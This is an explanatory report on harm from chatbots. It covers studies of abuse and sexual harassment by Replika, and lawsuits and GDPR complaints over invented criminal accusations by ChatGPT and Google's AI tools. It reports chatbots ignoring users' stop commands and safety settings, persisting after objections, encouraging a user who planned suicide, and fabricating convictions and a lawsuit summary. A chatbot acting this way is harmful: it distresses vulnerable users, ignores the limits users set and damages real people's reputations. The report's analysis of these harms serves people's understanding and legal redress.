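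Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts by hand and developed 13 categories of harmful behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4o then coded the rest. Its agreement with the researchers was acceptable but not high, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found harmful behavior in 22.7% of their sample, compared with 29.3% of the whole collection, so the model probably labeled more excerpts harmful than they would have.

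Verbal abuse and hate made up 9.4% of the roughly 10,300 harmful instances. A third of that was prejudiced opinions, for example about gay or autistic people. Verbal abuse itself accounted for 658 instances, or 6.4% of the total, and some of those insulted someone other than the user. Examples include "You're worthless", "You're a failure" and "You can't even get a girlfriend". In one role-play, Replika responded with obscene abuse after the user gave a reply a thumbs-down.

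But the 9.4% also excludes much that a user would experience as hostile. Zhang and colleagues put violence and threats of violence in role-play under physical aggression (8%), and unwanted sexual advances under sexual misconduct (16.3%). They classify a remark that a user "might as well" commit suicide, probably the closest match to Gemini's message, as self-harm. Another 13.2% of instances are disregard. In one, a parent told Replika that their daughter was being bullied, and it replied with a remark about it being Monday. The Cyberball experiments suggest that such indifference can hurt too.

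These figures count what the chatbot wrote, whether or not it hurt anyone. An excerpt qualified if the user expressed a negative emotion or the researchers thought the behavior could cause harm. Many posts gave no sign of how the user felt.

*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) used app reviews, which give more detail about users' reactions. The researchers began with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika on the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short reviews and, to save money, any longer than 68 tokens, which probably removed some of the most detailed accounts. An automatic filter then selected 35,105 negative reviews, and an OpenAI model picked out 1,040 of them that seemed to describe sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read all 1,040, rejected 240 as false alarms and analyzed the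 remaining 800.

In 22.1% of the 800 reviews, the chatbot persisted after the user had objected. In 13.2% it sent or requested unwanted photos, and in 10.6% it ignored safety features such as a command to stop or a setting that made it a friend or brother. Many reviewers described discomfort, disgust or anger, and a few described more severe distress. One reported numerous panic attacks and sleepless nights because the chatbot had said it would chase them. Another, who had installed the app to cope with anxiety, said it had left them traumatized and crying. These are self-reports, which the researchers reworded to protect users' privacy, and no clinician examined the users.

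These numbers don't show how common abuse is. The researchers identified about 0.5% of the reviews (800 of 154,315) as harassment complaints, but the share of users who experienced harassment could be much higher or lower. Most users never write a review, including some who are upset and just delete the app. On Reddit, people post screenshots that are funny, touching or appalling, so ordinary conversations are scarce. Calculating a rate would require the total number of users or conversations and the number that involved abuse, and neither research team had access to Replika's logs.

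The app also changed during those years. Harassment complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, around the time Replika's characters began sending erotic pictures, and fell after the company restricted sexual features. For part of the period Replika ran on GPT-2, which is now very old, so the reviews are a poor guide to how often current chatbots insult people, but better evidence of how people feel when one does.

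### Upset, distress and psychiatric injury

"Harm" in these studies ranges from a bad moment to a possible illness. It helps to separate upset, distress and psychiatric injury, because the law treats them differently. American claims for emotional distress generally require that the distress be severe. Namvarpour and colleagues note that the EU's revised product liability rules cover medically recognized psychological harm.

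Upset is an unpleasant feeling that passes within hours or a few days without treatment. There is good evidence that machines can cause it. The experiments in which people knew they were dealing with a computer directly support this, and many Replika users describe being upset by the chatbot.

Distress lasts longer than upset and interferes with sleep, work or relationships. The only evidence of distress from chatbot abuse is individual accounts. The Replika reviewer who lay awake on several nights seems to have been distressed, and Reddy's days of poor sleep are a borderline case. Laboratory studies provide little evidence about distress because they usually end within the hour. Hartgerink and colleagues found that the effect of exclusion did not depend on how much time had passed before the last questionnaire, but in most experiments participants complete that questionnaire at the end of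 the same session. Williams also theorizes that months or years of exclusion lead to a stage of helplessness and depression, but Hartgerink and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically produce this in a laboratory.

Psychiatric injury is a condition that a clinician can diagnose, such as an anxiety disorder or depression. None of the studies above diagnosed one in a person whom a chatbot had abused. Reddy spoke of "a sort of post-traumatic stress", but the standard American diagnostic manual reserves post-traumatic stress disorder for people exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, with symptoms that last more than a month. A cruel message would rarely qualify. Adjustment disorder, an unusually strong or disabling reaction to a stressful event, would be easier to diagnose because it doesn't require exposure to that kind of event. A clinician would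 still have to work out how much of the reaction came from the chatbot and how much from other things in the person's life.

In the invented case, the woman with the spreadsheet slept badly for a week and saw a doctor, so she would probably count as distressed. The visit would give her a dated medical record, which none of the Replika reviewers could offer, but it would not by itself be a diagnosis.

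### Who is more exposed?

Exclusion seems to hurt most people in the moment. Hartgerink and colleagues found a similar effect across ages, genders and countries. Differences between people may matter more for what happens afterward and for how often they meet a hostile chatbot.

Experiments tend to leave out the people who might react worst. Donate and colleagues accepted only healthy volunteers with no history of psychiatric treatment, then dropped three for high anxiety and depression scores. *Impact of social exclusion on salivary progesterone and estradiol in women* did include patients. It compared healthy women with women who had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves intense emotions and a fear of abandonment. After exclusion in Cyberball, the patients reported a much greater threat to their sense of belonging and other basic needs than the healthy women did.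 But they also reported more threat after a game in which they received the ball unusually often. The extra effect of exclusion on them was small and only just statistically significant.

There is little evidence about minors. Only 21 of the 800 harassment reviews came from people who said they were under age, although other minors may not have mentioned their age. These reviewers expressed disgust more often than fear, and some complained on behalf of other children. Some reviewers reported that the chatbot continued a sexual role-play after the user had said they were a minor. Zhang and colleagues warn that abusive chatbots could damage young people's ability to form relationships. This concern is reasonable, but they base it on research about abuse by humans rather than machines.

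Reddy had his sister beside him, but isolated people may have nobody to tell them that a message is nonsense. Namvarpour and colleagues add that people who rely on an app for emotional support may tolerate behavior that would make others delete the app, and so see more of the abuse.

Attachment to a companion chatbot probably makes its insults hurt more. A companion that calls someone a failure may be drawing on months of confidences, while a stranger would only be guessing. Grekin and colleagues review one experiment in which people confided more in a computer that first revealed something about itself. In another, patients in treatment for cocaine dependence rated their bond with a therapy program as positive, though weaker than their bond with a human counselor. Zhang and colleagues describe a Replika user who felt deeply hurt after the chatbot claimed to have been unfaithful, a claim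 that would probably have amused someone who was only testing it.

The danger is greatest for people in crisis, because the harm could be death rather than distress. The tests of companion apps described earlier used simulated users, who can't be hurt. Zhang and colleagues found 304 instances in which Replika encouraged, made light of or acted out self-harm or suicide. When one user announced a plan to die the next day, the chatbot encouraged them to do it mindfully. It was agreeing with the user, as chatbots did in the simulations. The study doesn't show what happened to that person.

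### How to measure the harm

An experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could have a language model mildly insult consenting adults during a task that matters to them, and tell half of them that a person wrote the insults. Questionnaires immediately afterward, the next day and a week later would show whether an insult hurts less when people know it came from a machine, and how quickly the hurt fades. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve messages like the one Reddy received, so evidence about the effects of severe abuse has to come from real use.

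Measuring how often chatbots abuse their users would require a vendor's logs. Researchers would draw a random sample of conversations, find the hostile replies and check them by hand. The sample would have to be very large, because if one conversation in 100,000 contained unprovoked abuse, ten million conversations would yield only about a hundred cases.

If the affected users agreed, researchers could then follow them for several months alongside similar users who had received normal replies. Clinicians who didn't know which group a person belonged to would interview everyone and look for diagnosable conditions. The comparison would be unusually fair because chatbots pick words partly at random. Two people can ask almost the same harmless question and only one of them gets abuse, much as if a researcher had assigned it by lot. Users who had provoked the chatbot or chosen a cruel character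 would have to be analyzed separately, because their abuse would not be down to chance in the same way.

A hundred cases would be enough to detect a common effect, such as a week of bad sleep, but not a rare one. If abuse caused a psychiatric illness in one user out of 500, the study would probably not find anyone with that illness. Researchers would need to combine the logs of several large vendors. The vendors have little reason to volunteer their logs, since any lasting harm the study found could become evidence in a lawsuit.

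## Is a false claim defamation if only the person it concerns has read it?

Defamation law mainly compensates people for damage to their reputation, not for distress. A false claim about a user in their private chat is therefore hard to treat as defamation, even when it is as bad as the one ChatGPT made about a Norwegian user.

### The Holmen complaint

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. The crimes and the trial never happened. In March 2025 noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organization, filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority, stating that nobody has ever accused him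 of a crime.

The story correctly said that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb describes the age gap it gave as "eerily similar" to the real one. A neighbor who recognized these facts would have had some reason to believe the rest. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen said he was most scared that someone might believe the story.

Nobody has established where the story came from. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder case. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen had made several other searches that day, including one for his brother, and had received stories that were all wrong. noyb conceded that those searches could have influenced the answer, but said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off and that the false answer could be reproduced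 from other accounts. However, noyb released only a screenshot, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out, and The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Without the full conversation, outsiders can't tell whether Holmen had mentioned his sons or his hometown. ChatGPT may also have named Trondheim by chance, since it is one of Norway's largest cities.

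When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he got what noyb calls a "template-answer". After noyb went public, an OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that the company had since improved by adding online search (Davies, *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*). OpenAI also pointed to a web page where people can request corrections and deletions. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb accepts that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer.

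noyb repeatedly describes the output as defamatory, yet it based the complaint on data protection law. A defamation suit would have faced an obvious difficulty, because Holmen was apparently the only person who had read the answer before he shared it.

### Why someone else has to read it

In most legal systems that derive from English law, a defamation claimant must prove publication. The California Courts of Appeal (2008) defined this as communication to a third person "who understands its defamatory meaning and application to the plaintiff". So a third person who can't tell whom the claim is about doesn't count.

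The rule follows from the tort's purpose, which CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* describes as protecting people against the reputational harm that false allegations cause. A reputation exists in other people's minds, so a false statement that reaches only its subject can't change it. Hurt feelings can increase the damages once a claimant has proved publication, but they can't substitute for that proof. People whose only harm is hurt feelings need a different claim, such as intentional infliction of emotional distress or, in Virginia, a tort called "insulting words", which doesn't require publication.

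The rule fits chatbots less well than it fits people. Someone who sends a false accusation only to its target has usually chosen to keep it private, but a chatbot might give the same answer to the next person who types the name. Holmen's fear was not irrational, but he could show only a risk to his reputation, and defamation law compensates harm that publication has caused. If another person does get the same answer, the target can sue over that.

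A false claim about a user in a private chat that only the user reads will normally not be defamation. In one chatbot case, a Delaware court remarked that the plaintiff might turn out to be the only recipient.

### People who have to repeat the falsehood themselves

A claimant usually can't get around the rule by showing the statement to others. In *Live Oak Publishing Co. v. Cohagan*, a 1991 California case, a newspaper company sued over material printed in its own paper. California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1708. Coerced Self-Publication* (2003), quotes that case's principle that a plaintiff "cannot manufacture a defamation cause of action" in this way. Under an exception in the instruction, the original speaker may be responsible if the target was under strong compulsion to repeat the statement and the speaker could have foreseen this.

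The typical claimant is a dismissed employee. In *Lewis v. Equitable Life Assurance Society*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1986, an insurer dismissed four employees for "gross insubordination" after a dispute about travel expenses. When prospective employers asked why they had left, they had to either lie or repeat the accusation. The court allowed them to sue the insurer over what they had been forced to tell others. American states disagree whether to accept this theory. Texas rejected it in 2017, according to the Media Law Resource Center's *Texas Rejects "Self-Publication Theory" of Defamation* (2017).

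Even where the exception exists, it would rarely help a chatbot's user. The Minnesota employees had to repeat the accusation to answer a common question honestly. If a job application asks the woman in the invented case whether a court has ever convicted her of fraud, she can honestly answer no, and hardly anyone will ask her what a chatbot has written about her. She might feel she should warn an employer who uses the same chatbot to check on staff, and that could be sensible, but it would be hard to call it compulsion. Holmen's story reached newspapers around the world because he and noyb chose to release it, with a clear statement that it was false.

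### Scotland's former rule

Scots law used to let people sue over a statement about them that nobody else had received, because it treated defamation partly as an affront to the person, an idea with roots in Roman law. The Scottish Government's explanatory notes to the *Defamation and Malicious Publication (Scotland) Act 2021* confirm that this was still the law when the Scottish Parliament passed the act.

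Section 1 of the *Defamation and Malicious Publication (Scotland) Act 2021* abolished the old rule. A claimant must now show that the statement was published to someone else and that its publication caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. According to the explanatory notes, Scottish courts are expected to follow a 2019 UK Supreme Court decision on the equivalent English provision, under which a claimant needs evidence of actual or likely harm and can't rely only on how bad the words are.

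Under the former rule, someone in Holmen's position in Scotland could have sued over a private chat, although he would still have had to persuade a court that OpenAI was responsible for the words. Under the current rule, his claim would fail because nobody else had seen the statement, and probably also because he could not show serious harm. The change took effect in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the old rule was of little use against chatbots.

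### The fraud claim in five situations

In the invented case, a chatbot falsely tells a woman that a court once convicted her of fraud. How the claim reaches anyone else determines whether it counts as published and who published it.

If only the user sees a private chat, there is no publication. If a colleague reads the message over the user's shoulder, the user has an arguable case but not a strong one. In the 2008 California decision, a third party read a defamatory fax sent to a general machine in the plaintiff's own office, and the court held that, on those facts, the sender had not published it. A chatbot's operator could likewise argue that it sent the text to its user and that somebody else happened to be there. The user would have a better argument if the operator had designed the chatbot for a shared screen, such as one in a classroom or a shop, where it should have expected other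 readers.

If a user creates a public link to the chat and sends it to a friend, the friend is a third-party reader, but she is the one who published the claim to him. The principle from *Live Oak* would normally defeat her suit against the operator. If the operator had made the chat public by default, or had labeled a button so badly that she didn't realize what it did, she could argue that the operator published the claim without her consent.

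If a neighbor asks the chatbot the same question about her and reads that she is a convicted fraudster, that is publication by the company's system rather than by her. But she needs the neighbor's transcript, because the chatbot may give a harmless answer the next time. It also matters why the neighbor asked. *§ 6.4.4.1 Publication*, a guide to Arizona law, counts a statement to the target's own agent as publication, but a company could still argue that a claimant who arranged the test had consented to the result. That argument would also apply to the false answers that noyb says it could reproduce from other accounts, if the people running the tests were working for Holmen. In Scotland or England, a single neighbor who didn't believe the claim would also be poor evidence of serious harm.

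Suppose the user has connected the chatbot to her email, and while arranging a meeting it falsely tells her manager that she has a conviction. The manager is a third party who knows her and can dismiss her, and the email might look like a confession because it came from her own account. This is clearly publication, but the operator could argue that the assistant was acting for her, which would make her the sender. That argument is good if she read and approved the draft, but much weaker if the assistant added the claim unasked and sent the email without showing her. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), OpenAI trains ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, to request confirmation before significant actions. If she was asked to confirm the email, the record of what she saw before doing so would be the most important evidence.

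Companies sometimes pay people to read conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such project at OpenAI. Reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes roughly where the person may live. OpenAI says a filter removes personal information first, but acknowledges that it can miss some. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see certain personal information.

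If the fraud claim reaches a reviewer with her name still in it, the company that passed on the chat has arguably published it. Courts differ on messages that stay inside one organization. The Arizona guide counts communication between two agents of the same company as publication. In Virginia, *7.3 Publication of the Communication* reports a debate that began with supervisors dictating letters to secretaries, which a number of courts did not treat as publication. Outside contractors are a little further removed from the company than a secretary, which should help her argue that the claim was published. But if the filter has removed her name and nothing else identifies her, the claim has not been published in the legal sense, because the reviewer can't connect it with her. Even a reviewer who learns her name is rating a chatbot for mistakes, and so has less reason than her manager to believe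 the claim.

She may also never find out that a reviewer read the chat. European data protection law is more helpful to her on this point than defamation law. Constantin reports a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to tell people about the possible recipients of their data doesn't depend on whether a recipient could identify them. If the reviewer had no idea who she was, her defamation claim would fail, but the company would still have that duty.

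### Rights that don't depend on publication

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies in Norway. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. The law applies to creating, storing or displaying such data, whether or not anyone besides Holmen read the answer.

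Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require every sentence to be true. noyb argued that OpenAI had admitted it couldn't comply, because its terms warn that output may not accurately reflect real people. But a warning that errors will happen doesn't prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps against them. noyb is right, though, that a warning can't replace those steps. OpenAI took one such step when it added web search. Another would be to train the model to say when it has no reliable information about a private individual, which would have prevented the answer about Holmen.

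Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 entitles them to have data erased in certain circumstances, including when the controller has used it unlawfully. Under Article 82, a person who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach can claim compensation, unless the controller proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

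The EU's Court of Justice ruled on compensation for non-material damage in May 2023, in a case against Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company. The company had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people favored. It linked one man to a party whose views he found offensive, and he sought €1,000 for being upset, losing confidence in the company and feeling exposed. The company had not passed this information to anyone else. The court held that a claimant must prove damage and a causal link as well as a breach of the GDPR, but that national courts can't reject a claim because the damage is not serious enough.

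That case is close to Holmen's because a computer produced a claim about a man, he found it offensive, and the company had told nobody else. In another judgment that December, the court accepted that fear of what others might do with personal data can be damage, though national courts must check that the fear is well founded. Holmen could rely on this, since his main fear was that someone would read the story and believe it. OpenAI could reply that the fear became less reasonable once ChatGPT had stopped producing the story.

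This is a much lower bar for users than American law sets for emotional distress. A few bad nights might be enough, if the user can prove them and show that inaccurate data caused them. Awards may be small, however, because national courts set the amount and damages are meant to compensate the claimant, not punish the company. The accuracy principle also does not cover pure insults. "A stain on the universe" is not inaccurate data, so Reddy could not have used the principle against Google's message.

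### Can a vendor say that the model stores no such record?

A vendor might reply that there is nothing to correct, because the language model has no record listing false convictions for Holmen and generated the murder story only when he asked. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) similarly describe a hallucination as new content rather than a copy of an error in the training data. They say that whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears to be fact or fiction.

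By that test, the answer about Holmen looks like personal data. He asked a factual question, and the reply gave his full name, a real city, a date and a prison sentence, in the style of a news summary. The result would be different if he had asked for a crime story with himself as the villain. It doesn't matter that no record was stored, because the reply was information about him as soon as it appeared on the screen.

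The vendor usually also stores the conversation, which in Holmen's case links his name to the false conviction. noyb noted that his chat was still stored when it complained. A company can find and delete a chat log like any other record. noyb adds that OpenAI trains its models on chats by default, so an uncorrected falsehood could become training text. One chat among billions is unlikely to have much effect, but the company can remove that risk by excluding the chat from training.

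The argument about storage is stronger when a user wants the company to correct the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must assess how likely it is that someone could extract such data from it. This doesn't settle Holmen's case because, as far as anyone knows, the murder claim was never in the training data. Repeated tests would be more useful. If a model named him as a murderer in most of a thousand fresh chats, it would be hard to deny that the claim was in some sense in the model. If it did so only once, there would be little in the model to correct. noyb's claim that it could reproduce the answer therefore matters a good deal, but noyb has not published the evidence.

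### Is blocking enough?

Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* recounts noyb's first complaint about hallucinations, which noyb filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024 because ChatGPT got a public figure's date of birth wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block the data on certain prompts. noyb rejects this solution because the false information stays in the system, and the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shows to others.

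Blocking would give Holmen much of what he wants in practice, since his main fear is that other people will read the claim. But a filter that looks for his name could miss a question about "the father of three from Trondheim", and it would stop the chatbot from discussing anyone else with the same name. For someone with a public career, blocking could also suppress everything that is true, which makes it a poor substitute for correcting what is false. The woman in the invented case would probably be satisfied if a chatbot refused to discuss her, but a doctor whose patients look her up might not be.

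noyb's own remedy has problems too. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to produce certain words, but it doesn't remove a fact in the way that deleting a database entry does, and Betley and colleagues showed that narrow training can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. noyb itself says elsewhere that a person can't be sure the output is gone unless the company retrains the entire model. No regulator is likely to order that for one false biography.

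A more realistic order could require OpenAI to delete the stored answer, keep the chat out of training, filter the specific false claim rather than the name, and test the model repeatedly to check that the claim doesn't return. That would probably count as taking every reasonable step, even though nobody could prove that the model would never repeat the claim.

### Where the complaint stands

noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to decide the case. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads on cross-border complaints, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb argued that this office was a sales operation with no real power over the model. It had found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, and it accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies "by inaction". The argument hasn't kept the case in Norway. noyb's online record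 of the case lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead authority in its latest entry, from June 30, 2025. In November 2026 the record still described the complaint as pending, 20 months after noyb filed it.

There is little public sign of progress. The Data Protection Commission announced three new inquiries in 2025, and none concerned OpenAI, although a regulator can handle a complaint without announcing an inquiry. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) groups observations on AI under six headings, including transparency and children but not accuracy. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), from December 4, deals with the use of private messages and sensitive data to train models.

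EU governments are discussing changes to the GDPR. In September 2026 noyb published a leaked draft, which it strongly opposes. noyb says the draft would generally let companies use personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent. The change noyb describes would not necessarily defeat Holmen's complaint, because permission to use data is separate from the duty to keep it accurate.

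Even if the Irish data protection authority upheld his entire complaint, Holmen would not receive any money. noyb asked for a fine, which would go to the state, and a data protection authority can't award damages under Article 82. He would have to sue for compensation, which he can do in Norway without waiting for the Irish decision. He would then have to prove how the answer affected him, and the complaint says only that it left him "deeply troubled".

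## How have courts handled false claims that other people could read?

Unlike Holmen, the plaintiffs in the leading American lawsuits say that a chatbot or an AI search summary showed other people false claims about them. The plaintiff is usually the person whose name the user typed, rather than the user, like the woman in the invented case once her neighbor asks about her. Besides publication, the plaintiff has to show that a reader would understand the claim as fact, that the company was at fault and, in most cases, that the claim caused some harm.

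### Five lawsuits

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT to research the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT correctly summarized passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first replied that it could not open the link, ABA Journal reports. After further requests, it invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was false, and he never published it.

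Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent reasons for her ruling: a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage.

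Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued two companies. The first was Meta, whose chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. According to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta took him on as an adviser and settled in August 2025, so no judge ruled on the claim.

PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Robert Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million in October 2025. He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include an accusation that he raped a minor, and claims that he was convicted of assault and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't argue that any of the statements is true. It asked the court to dismiss the suit, but Judge Meghan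 Adams refused on July 24, 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Errors by Bard, an earlier chatbot, are part of the background, but all 22 statements date from 2025. A Google spokesperson had said that the complaint mostly concerned Bard's errors, which the company dealt with in 2023, and Claims Journal also described the ruling as being about Bard.

The other two suits concern AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some customers said they had canceled after seeing on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit.

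James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. The television series *Black Bird* tells how Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison, so Google's system may have merged the two men. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

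### Did other people receive the claim?

Walters could name Riehl as the person who read ChatGPT's statements, and nobody disputed what they said. Starbuck's position was weaker. Google objected that he had not said who received the 22 statements or in what circumstances.

Starbuck had described two people without naming them, and Adams held that a plaintiff doesn't have to name such people in the complaint. One was a woman who asked Starbuck whether "all those women" had really accused him. Her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his causes, and a member had pulled up a biography written by Google's AI. The other was a stranger who believed, from the same kind of source, that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot.

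Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's own output that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't accuse its AI of constantly making things up about him and then rely on its output. Adams kept the number in the case. She wrote that it was at least possible that the system tracks its users, had counted them correctly and had not been manipulated into giving that answer. If so, other people had received some falsehood about Starbuck, and she inferred that they had received at least some of the 22 statements. She acknowledged that it was still an open question whether the recipient was "just Starbuck himself".

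This reasoning depends on Delaware's low standard for surviving a motion to dismiss. The judge has no evidence yet at that stage. She accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, reads even vague ones in his favor, and asks whether it is reasonably conceivable that he could win. Adams described the test as possibility rather than probability, and noted that federal courts set a higher standard, that a claim be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a summary of a discussion between two law professors, calls Delaware's rules "unusually permissive". Durkin's ruling for Keene may therefore be more encouraging for plaintiffs, because Keene's case had to meet the federal standard.

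The figure of 2.8 million is close to worthless as evidence. A chatbot without access to Google's usage records would have no basis for the number, and it can generate a false statistic as easily as a false conviction. Starbuck may no longer need the figure, because the case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. He can ask for logs of the answers Google's tools gave to people who typed his name. If Google has kept them, the logs could show how many strangers read the accusations, which might be thousands or almost none.

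The logs may also show who asked the questions. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and that he "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". His lawyer, Krista Baughman, called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". The 22 statements are dated exactly, and five are from August 14, which suggests that somebody was testing the tools and writing down the answers. If Starbuck or his staff did that, he will need to show that other people read the statements. His side admitted at the hearing that it would probably have to find and question the two people who had approached him.

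### Would a reader take it as fact?

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes Georgia's rule that a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's unusual position. Riehl had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, and in this conversation it had told him that it could not open the link and that its information ended before the lawsuit began. He was also on the foundation's board, so he was well placed to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI also gave general warnings that output may be inaccurate.

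Lawyers disagree about how much those general warnings contributed to the ruling. The law firm Benesch reads it as holding that the disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would see the output as an assertion of fact. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, defends the result as good policy because it rewards companies for warning people. The law professor Eric Goldman is more doubtful, observing in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such disclaimers defeat liability, there is no point in bringing any lawsuit of this kind. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that a law clinic that filed a brief in the case had made a similar objection, warning that OpenAI was asking for "categorical immunity".

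Google relied heavily on *Walters* in Delaware, but Adams set it aside, partly because the two states' laws differ. According to Google, the Georgia court had also asked whether the actual recipient believed the claim. In Delaware, a plaintiff must prove only that a third party would understand the statement to be defamatory, so a particular reader's skepticism is no defense. Her other reason was that Cason had ruled after discovery, when she knew what Riehl had seen and what he already knew. Adams had no such record, and she thought it unreasonable to expect a plaintiff to supply one before discovery had begun.

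She postponed the question of disclaimers for the same reason. Starbuck had not mentioned any in his complaint. Google asked her to take judicial notice of them, that is, to accept their contents without the usual proof. She declined because she couldn't tell which warnings had appeared to the people who read about him, how prominent they were or what they said. Her opinion therefore leaves open whether a disclaimer can protect a company from liability for a false statement. It also leaves open whether a computer's output can be defamatory at all, because Google had conceded that point for the purposes of the motion.

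*Walters* is weak support for the view that a general disclaimer is enough, because Riehl also had several specific reasons for doubt. In the invented case, the neighbor who asks a chatbot about the woman has probably seen a warning that it can make mistakes, but he has no private knowledge of her past and no sign in the conversation that this answer is wrong. A newspaper that called her a fraudster would be unlikely to escape liability by printing "some of these stories may be wrong" on every page.

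A warning that people have read and understood can still change what a reasonable reader believes, and reasonable readers know more about hallucinations now than they did in 2023. Google made this argument too, citing "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination", according to Mind Matters (2025), which criticizes the company for it. But knowing that a system sometimes errs doesn't make people disregard what it tells them about a stranger. The woman who approached Starbuck followed the disclaimers' advice and checked the answer with someone who would know, but the accusations had already come up in her group. According to Wolf River, some customers backed out and only later told the company why. Another raised Google's statements with the company and canceled even though the chief executive said they were false.

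People may also trust an AI Overview more than a chat. It appears in a search engine, where they are used to looking up facts, and it has links that look like evidence. Wolf River says that Google cited numerous sources for the supposed lawsuit, none of which mentioned one. Keene says that an Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was sentenced to life in prison, but the Wikipedia article didn't say that.

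### Whose fault is an invented accusation?

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. In general, a private person suing over a matter of public concern must show at least negligence. A public figure must show actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases.

Walters failed on both. Cason treated him as a public figure because he was a prominent commentator on gun rights with an audience of about 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his program. She also found that he had not proved negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from the company's expert that it led the industry in reducing mistaken output. He mainly argued that OpenAI should not have released a system it knew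 would hallucinate. Cason replied that "such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

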